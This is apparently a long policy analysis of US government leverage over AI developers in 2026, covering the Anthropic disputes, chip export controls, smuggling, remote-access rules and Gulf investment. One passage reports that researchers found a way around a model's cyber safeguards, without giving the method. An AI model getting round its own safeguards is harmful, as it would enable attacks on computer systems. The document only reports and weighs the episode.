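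Deleting two clauses from a contract takes almost no engineering or computing, so on these assumptions Anthropic had other reasons for valuing its two limits at more than $1.6 billion. Some could be commercial, since employees might have resigned and cautious customers might have left. But Amodei gave conscience as his reason, which the inequality leaves out unless C includes it.

The government later weakened this kind of threat in court. It argued that Anthropic could have secretly altered its model even after accepting the Pentagon's terms. Lin took this as a concession that accepting them wouldn't have spared the company. But a threat gives a firm a reason to comply only if complying makes the punishment less likely. If q is the chance of punishment after complying, the condition becomes:

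C ≤ B + (p − q)L

If p is 50% and q is 40%, the threat of a $3 billion loss is worth only $300 million as an incentive. The next developer to face such a demand will know about this argument, which Anthropic couldn't have known about in February.

The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic accept its terms, but it could stop using Claude and buy from other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Hegseth had already said that other vendors never raised the same concerns. The punishment may also have made other companies more compliant, since trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

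### The letter of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department had more success with its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These are two versions of the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable was available to the general public with strong safeguards, some of which were removed in Mythos, the version available only to a limited group.

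A US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help people attack computer systems, according to press reports summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Mayer Brown criticises the letter's legal basis but accepts that this worry had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities.

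Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that the only way around the safeguards it had seen was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new frontier model if one narrow weakness justified a recall.

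That last point seems right to me if the standard was perfection, since Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every such bypass. But the letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders can't tell what standard the department applied. Anthropic also isn't a neutral judge of how serious the weakness was.

### How a rule about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Export law also applies inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The letter therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, as well as customers abroad.

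Anthropic could perhaps have blocked foreign internet addresses quickly, but that would have missed a French student in Boston and blocked an American living in Paris, to whom the rule didn't apply. To tell such users apart, Anthropic would have had to check their citizenship or immigration status, which a chatbot company doesn't normally ask about.

Business customers made this even harder. Many companies connect their own software to a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Suppose an American company builds Fable into a tool for its programmers, one of whom is Canadian. Anthropic can see which company's account the requests come from, but not who typed them. Greenberg Traurig notes that automated systems can also send a foreign employee's work to a model without the employee choosing to use the model.

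Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

The legal basis for this was shaky. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had previously controlled model weights, under a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce, but never a model as such. The department had stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it. The rule on foreign military intelligence that the department cited applies only to particular countries, such as China and Russia.

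Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Anthropic complied and negotiated.

### How access came back

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic could then provide Mythos to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic reopened international access to Fable with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski report no other concession by the company.

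The inequality explains why Anthropic complied with this demand within hours, after resisting the Pentagon for months. Export violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million each, and prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals. If prosecutors had charged Anthropic over just 10,000 foreign users, the fines could have reached $10 billion. Officials could check in minutes whether a foreigner still had access to the models, so p was high even though the legal theory was weak. The cost C was the temporary loss of two products.

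The shutdown gave Anthropic a reason to agree to further demands. In the second quarter of 2026, the company was earning about $126 million a day. If Fable brought in a quarter of that and no customers switched to an older Claude model, 18 days offline would have cost about $570 million. A few weeks of work on safeguards is cheap by comparison. A court case could have taken months, so Anthropic had good reason to improve the safeguards even if it expected to win.

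This gave the government some power to direct Anthropic, because officials could test the safeguards by prompting the model and the company already had staff working on them. But officials can't learn by prompting a model whether an employee could copy its weights onto a drive.

### Why other countries may build their own AI

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode gives other states a reason to reduce their dependence on American AI. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no claim under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

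Woodward and Rogoyski mainly compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal deliberately, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, and China and Russia also have their own. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances about AI are even less credible, because private companies supply it and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

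The obvious difficulty for countries that want to train their own frontier models is cost. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. They don't expect most countries to train their own models, and instead recommend a mixture of measures, such as negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, sharing capacity with neighbours and keeping open-weight models as a backup.

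These backups are improving but still lag behind closed models. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times with their safeguards off. A country that switches to Chinese models also depends on China continuing to release new ones, although it can keep those it has already downloaded.

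I think Woodward and Rogoyski are right about the incentive, but foreign customers will probably leave slowly. For the next few years, a foreign bank or ministry that wants the best model will usually have to buy an American one. In the longer run, each shutdown drives some foreign customers away, leaving the government fewer sales it can threaten to block. An American government that wants to keep this leverage therefore has a reason to use it rarely.

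### Requests and voluntary promises

The government can also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers and officials to work together on releasing frontier models. On 26 June OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown, whose account doesn't name the company, quotes it as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks.

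OpenAI may have agreed partly because it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. It could have worried about getting a similar letter even without a public threat. It also wanted to help design the permanent process, and a release that officials had approved would be easier to defend if somebody later misused the model. The timing suggests that the Anthropic letter influenced OpenAI's decision, but doesn't prove it.

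Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. If these reports are correct, the government has gained a say over sales without passing a law or issuing an order that anyone could challenge. This is convenient for officials and quick for companies, but customers and competitors can't see the criteria for approval.

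On 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*).

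An external auditor could catch a sham security programme, but only if the auditor examined the protection of model weights and reported to someone with the power to act. A company that ignores the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. The accord's practical force depends on whether companies expect the government to use its other powers against them.

### Is this "soft nationalization"?

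Deric Cheng and co-authors at the AI research group Convergence Analysis predicted something like this in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They argued that the US government would gain control of the leading developers gradually, by combining policy tools and using stronger ones as its security concerns grew. This would blur the line between regulation and nationalisation, and the government would take full ownership only as a last resort. They thought a takeover in the form of a new Manhattan Project was unlikely because the industry was already too large and too deeply embedded in the economy.

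Much of this fits the events of 2026. Officials influenced who could use Mythos and when the public could have GPT-5.6 without owning a share of either company. Their concern about cyberattacks grew as the models improved, and within ten days they moved from voluntary cooperation to requiring a licence. The government never took over a developer or carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

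The record so far is more erratic than the gradual buildup of control that soft nationalization implies. The government withdrew the June directive after less than three weeks, and a judge struck down much of the February blacklisting. The accord that followed in September was voluntary.

The government also did not act as though it had one plan. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for putting too many restrictions on its model, and the Commerce Department then shut off a model because its restrictions were too weak. These positions can be reconciled, since the first concerned the military's own use and the second misuse by others. But the Pentagon was still defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court while other agencies were seeking the company's help with cyber defence.

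Cheng and co-authors also expected that the government could satisfy its security concerns in nearly all scenarios by combining such tools. The events of 2026 don't support that yet. The government controlled access to particular models for a few weeks and obtained tighter safeguards on one of them. It didn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to protect their weights against theft, and a licensing requirement wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from running Mythos if it stole the weights.

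## Export controls on AI chips and their effect on investment

A thief who copies a model's weights still needs thousands of advanced chips to serve the model to many users, and a rival needs even more to train its own model. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which AI chips China can get. Few companies can make these chips, and nearly all of them depend on American technology, so the US government has leverage even over the foreign ones.

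### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC's best production lines need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

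The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to a chip made abroad if certain American technology or software went directly into making it, or if the factory's essential equipment came from such technology. TSMC's Taiwanese factories contain American machines, so TSMC needs a US licence to ship a controlled chip to China, even if the chip never passes through the United States.

TSMC could ignore the rule, but it would risk losing the American machines, spare parts and software that its factories couldn't run for long without. In the inequality C ≤ B + pL, the possible loss L is close to the value of the whole business, so Washington doesn't need to offer anything in return. Washington has less control over ASML, whose exports need Dutch licences. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, but its refusal has depended on American persuasion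 as well as American law.

### Thresholds and the chips designed to pass under them

The Commerce Department decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

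TPP = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on its measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the H100, but Nvidia had slowed its links to 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence.

A year later the department stopped using link speed as a test and extended the controls to many weaker chips, in some cases starting at a performance score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370.

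The H20 was more useful than its score suggests because its memory delivered data faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters for inference, since the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory while generating an answer. Nvidia had reduced the computing performance that the government's score measured but kept the memory fast, which the score didn't take into account. A January 2026 rule added a limit on memory speed for chips going to China.

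Designing chips to stay under an export threshold is risky for a company because the government can change the threshold after the chips are made. When the Commerce Department suddenly required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders that it couldn't easily use for other customers.

### Policy on sales to China

| Date | Decision in Washington | Response |
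|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the most powerful AI chips | Nvidia designs the H800 |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, with no test of link speed | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales resume; the government asks for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages purchases |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, for 25% of the revenue | Beijing limits purchases |
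| By May 2026 | Licences for 879,868 chips | Almost no deliveries |
| August 2026 | No change | Beijing lets in the first H200s |
| November 2026 | New rule on renting chips remotely | Nvidia stops H200 shipments to China |

The August 2025 deal brought in very little. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, and 15% of that is $7.5 million.

Allowing H200 sales to China was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory is faster than either chip's. It was still roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The January 2026 rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence. Sellers instead had to meet conditions,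 such as proving that American customers had enough supply.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decides on these licences after consulting other departments. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). That article's source is The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which relied on three unnamed people.

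Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), and BIS approved only about a quarter of them. Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it sought, while Tencent got all 150,000.

About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. But Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that three of the four, including Alibaba, weren't on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved their licences. The fourth, Tencent, was on the list and had a 17% share.

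### Beijing's veto

A US export licence may not lead to a sale if the customer's government objects to the purchase. In January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told some technology companies that they would allow purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips only in special circumstances, such as university research. By May about ten Chinese firms had US permission to buy the chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the firms pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

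Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Beijing began admitting some case by case for ByteDance and Tencent, but the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

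Nvidia's H200 sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, or 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. In November the company stopped all shipments, including those that the US government had already approved.

China's own restrictions reduce the US government's leverage over Nvidia. The US government can offer an export licence as a benefit B in return for better behaviour, and the threat to withdraw the licence is part of L. Both B and L shrink when China may refuse the chips anyway.

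### What the 25% payment does

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for production, was 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026. If the H200 has a similar margin, a $10 billion order works out like this:

| | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of production | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Payment to the US government | $0 | $2.5 billion |
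| Left for Nvidia before other costs | $7.5 billion | $5 billion |

Nvidia loses a third of its gross profit on the sale but still earns a profit of twice its production costs, so the sale is well worth making. The government could take almost 75% of the revenue before Nvidia would lose money on the order. When chips are scarce, however, Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere at the same price and keep the full $7.5 billion in gross profit, so a Chinese buyer would have to pay a third more to be equally attractive.

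The Treasury gets $2.5 billion only if officials approve the order. An official who thinks the sale would help the Chinese military therefore has to argue that a harm nobody can put a dollar value on outweighs a large, certain sum. It isn't clear that the money has swayed any decision so far, since the government's quarter of $2.4 billion is only $600 million. But if Chinese companies had bought all 879,868 approved chips at, say, $30,000 each, the government's share would have been about $6.6 billion.

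The payment also has an awkward legal basis, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government's solution is to route the chips through US territory on their way to China and collect the payment there. This detour gave China another reason not to buy the chips, since Engadget reports that it made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities in them.

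### Smuggling and the people who are supposed to stop it

To smuggle chips, a company in a country with looser rules orders servers, claims that it will use them there, and resells them to a buyer in China, often through several shell companies. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China this way in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

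Suppose a reseller buys $10 million of servers and sells them in China for $15 million. The civil fine for an export violation can be twice the value of the transaction, here at least $20 million. Ignoring prison, smuggling pays if the chance of punishment is below 20%, because

0.8 × $5 million = 0.2 × $20 million

A shell company can escape punishment by closing before the fine arrives. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers can't close so easily, so they are better targets for enforcement. They also know more than the Bureau of Industry and Security about who is ordering what.

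Nvidia put Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, on an internal "no sell list" in June 2025 while still defending its dealings in public, and later gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of its sales to the company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress's Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, a Bloomberg report, describes a call that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, made to Kessler in late summer 2025 to ask whether BIS had been involved in Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive. In the following weeks, investigators had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler. It also reports that the bureau was losing experienced staff, which caused bottlenecks. A BIS spokesperson disputed claims of mismanagement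 and said that limiting the flow of information was normal in national security work.

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, but the government restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then developed the H20 to comply with the new rules. In April 2025, the government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations.

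Huang testified to lawmakers under oath on 1 December, but accounts of what he conceded differ. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, says he admitted that Nvidia chips had reached China. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips, without specifically saying that they were Nvidia's.

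Teter testified the next day. Huang had pointed to Teter as the person in charge of complying with export controls, but Teter said it wasn't really him, so Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of it (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026)).

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. Nvidia takes in that much revenue in less than five hours. The bureau must use the same money to police every other controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. A larger budget would pay for more inspectors abroad, but it wouldn't help much if the bureau's leaders didn't want an investigation to go ahead.

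Nvidia has promised to hire a chief compliance officer and to require location-tracking software. The requirement will apply to certain overseas cloud customers, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Such software can measure how quickly a chip responds to a message from a known server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This method can detect when a chip moves or stops responding, but it can't recover the chip.

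No law required Nvidia to take these steps. It took them within weeks of the scandal, while Congress was preparing new restrictions, so the threat of legislation probably contributed to the decision. Nvidia also had a reputation to repair.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can use banned chips without smuggling any by renting computing time over the internet from a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. BIS had long advised that its rules didn't cover this, just as they didn't cover the remote use of software.

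A US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

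"Knowledge" here includes what a supplier ought to have found out. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule also applies to chips already installed, so an operator that later starts renting to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

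Companies can still operate below this threshold, as with the earlier ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. The rule would count the chips together if they shared work as a single system, which makes it harder to train a large model this way, but each group of 700 could still run a model that answers users' questions. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. The same chips can run a language model, so an inspector would have to check what the chips are used for as well as who the customer is.

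BIS's legal authority to restrict remote access to chips is uncertain, as was the authority for the June letter to Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had supported a bill, which Congress hasn't passed, that would give it that power. Most of the affected companies are foreign, and those that want more American chips have good reason to comply without waiting for a court ruling.

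The rule could change where companies build data centres. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. An American hyperscaler can therefore get chips for a site in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor.

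Lenders also face a new risk. If the tenant in the earlier example of a $10 billion data centre is Chinese, the data centre must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face restrictions on future chips. Without the licence, the builder may lose the rent but would still owe the bank about $1.14 billion a year. Banks will probably check who owns a tenant before they lend, and they may do so more carefully than a government inspector because their own money is at stake.

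The rule also exposed a split inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Agencies don't usually disown their rules in this way. Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*, relaying an Axios report, gives a possible reason. Unnamed officials said that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion three times in 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler had resisted each time. The Commerce Department denies part of this account. If the rest is right, the chance p that the government would carry out a threat was low for a reason unrelated to courts or private wealth.

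### Do lost sales starve research?

Chip companies have long argued that export controls weaken American technology, because a company with fewer sales has less money for research. Nvidia's results offer a test:

| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $57.0 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $51.2 billion | $89.0 billion | $107.6 billion |
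| Sales of H20s or H200s to China | about $0.05 billion | less than $0.9 billion | $2.4 billion |

In its July results, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre revenue from China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia beat that forecast by almost $8 billion. Without the H200 sales to China, its revenue would still have been 99% higher than a year earlier.

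Nvidia's spending on research hasn't suffered either. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, which included the H20 ban and the collapse in Chinese orders, the company raised its operating expenses, most of which go to research, from $11.7 billion to $16.7 billion. In the quarter to July 2026, it spent $8.2 billion on operating expenses and earned $64 billion in operating income.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has valued China's AI market at $50 billion a year. If Nvidia won all of it at a 75% margin and paid the government a quarter of the revenue, it would gain $25 billion a year before other costs. That is less than half of what Nvidia already earned in a single quarter, so a lack of cash isn't limiting its research.

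The argument could be stronger for other companies and at other times. American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment have relied on China for a much larger share of their sales than Nvidia has. Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes while hyperscalers keep increasing their spending, but if they cut back, its lost sales in China would matter more.

### Do restrictions create demand for Chinese chips?

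Huang's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. He made it in testimony described in Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), and said that American companies should compete in China within security limits.

Export controls could plausibly strengthen Huawei. A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to try Huawei's, which are slower and need different software. If it can't, it becomes Huawei's customer. It reports faults and rewrites its programs for Huawei's chips, and its payments help fund the next design. Once it has done this work, it may not switch back. Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) quotes experts who make the same prediction, but Global Times is a Chinese state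 newspaper, and the Chinese government would like US officials to believe the prediction whether or not it is true.

The H200 episode counts against part of this argument. Washington offered a much better chip than before, but Beijing still told companies to hold back. China evidently wants its own chip industry even when it can buy American chips, so loosening the controls may not win back many customers. The episode is not a clean test, though, because any buyer would have hesitated over an offer that came with a 25% payment, a detour through the United States and the risk that a future president would cancel it.

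Chinese chipmakers may also be unable to meet demand, because their factories have no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and limited access to the best memory. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, estimated that the AI chips Huawei made that year would have about 5% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's, falling to about 2% in 2027. He multiplied the number of chips Huawei could produce by the performance of each. The production figure is the weaker part of the estimate, because outsiders have to guess how many chips China's factories make and how many of those work.

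### How much computing power has China lost?

Nobody can directly measure how export controls have affected Chinese investment in AI chips, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had about 15%. By its estimate, the count covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive. The gap also reflects far higher spending by American companies.

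Based on licence records, Nvidia's H200 sales to China came to at most $3.3 billion in the two quarters to October 2026. At an assumed price of $25,000–35,000 per chip, that is roughly 70,000–130,000 chips. The lower figure counts only the second quarter's sales.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to sell | more than 3.4 million |
| BIS had approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Nvidia probably sold by October 2026 | 70,000–130,000 |

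On these figures, about 2.5 million chips lacked American approval, and another 750,000 to 800,000 had been approved but hadn't reached their buyers. Beijing's restrictions probably held up most of those. The 2.5 million figure probably overstates the loss, because companies that expect a partial refusal ask for more than they need. The figures also leave out AMD's shipments, and BIS may have granted more licences after May.

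An H200 uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, networking and cooling, so the 879,868 approved chips would have needed about 1.2 gigawatts. That is similar to the power demand of one of the five giant data centres that operators expected to open in 2026, though the chips in a new American site perform more computation per watt. Nvidia actually sold about as many chips as smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 alone. The controls have evidently kept large numbers of chips from Chinese companies, but officials need a better count of smuggled and rented chips to know how well the controls work.

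### The bills before Congress

So far the president has been able to tighten or loosen chip controls largely as he likes. In 2025 Congress considered the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, but dropped it from the final defence bill. The Nvidia scandal revived interest in such laws, and The Business Times lists four that lawmakers were considering in early December 2026.

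The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales, so a president could no longer promise Beijing or Nvidia a licence on his own authority. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking, so Nvidia couldn't drop its new tracking system once the scandal faded. The remote-access bill would give the November rule a stronger legal basis.

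The Match Act would press allied countries to stop servicing chip-making machines in China. It may matter more in the long run than other export controls, since these machines limit how many chips Huawei can get, but it also depends more on foreign governments.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips are needed. Republican leaders may pass some anyway, because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could then write stricter terms.

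## Foreign investors, investment screening and licences tied to investment

A government can also use chip licences to attract investment. The Gulf states have oil money that American AI developers want, and they need American permission to buy the best chips. The United States has agreed to license chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in return for investment. One sheikh there oversees both the main buyer of chips and a large investor in American developers.

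### Gulf money in American AI

That investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm that the AI company G42 and the state-owned investor Mubadala launched in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also controls G42. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, has invested in xAI.

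MGX helped lead two of the largest funding rounds of 2026, Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March. These totals include every investor's money, not just MGX's. MGX also invests money from outside the UAE. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America contributed to its new fund, and that MGX plans to spend about $10 billion a year.

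MGX also owns data centres. With partners, it has bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM, projects that the companies in MGX's portfolio will have contracts for more than 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Much of that capacity may not have been built yet.

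### Votes, board seats and the next funding round

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.7 trillion. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had by then made a paper gain of about $20 billion, so MGX must own at least 1.1% of Anthropic. It probably owns less than 5%, because Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon and Alphabet are the only significant shareholders the prospectus discloses.

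A stake of that size carries few votes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect and remove most of the board. The ordinary voting shares carry the other 49.9%. If MGX owned 2% of the company in voting shares, and Amazon's and Alphabet's combined 28% carried no votes, MGX would have about 1.4% of the votes. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board.

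MGX has more say in TikTok's American joint venture, where it holds 15% and one of seven board seats. Its small vote at Anthropic therefore reflects the terms Anthropic set.

An investor can also gain influence without voting rights if the company expects to need more of its money. Anthropic at first refused Gulf investment on national security and moral grounds, but later reversed that decision. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei wrote that he wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf. He acknowledged that the prospect of money in later rounds could give the investors some "soft power". He planned to accept what money he could get without conditions and resist any further demands.

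### What CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business, meaning the power to decide important matters for the business. No fixed ownership percentage defines control, but a stake of 10% or less doesn't count as control if the investor is purely passive.

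Since 2020 the committee can also review smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A small stake qualifies only if it gives the investor at least one of these rights:

- access to technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, a seat as an observer, or the right to nominate someone
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

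Most filings are voluntary. An investor must file in advance if it is buying at least 25% of the votes in such a company and a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor. An investor must also file in advance if the deal gives it control or one of the rights above and the company makes technology that requires a licence to export to that investor. The committee has 45 days to review a deal and usually up to 45 more to investigate it. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block it. He can also order an investor to sell a stake that nobody reported.

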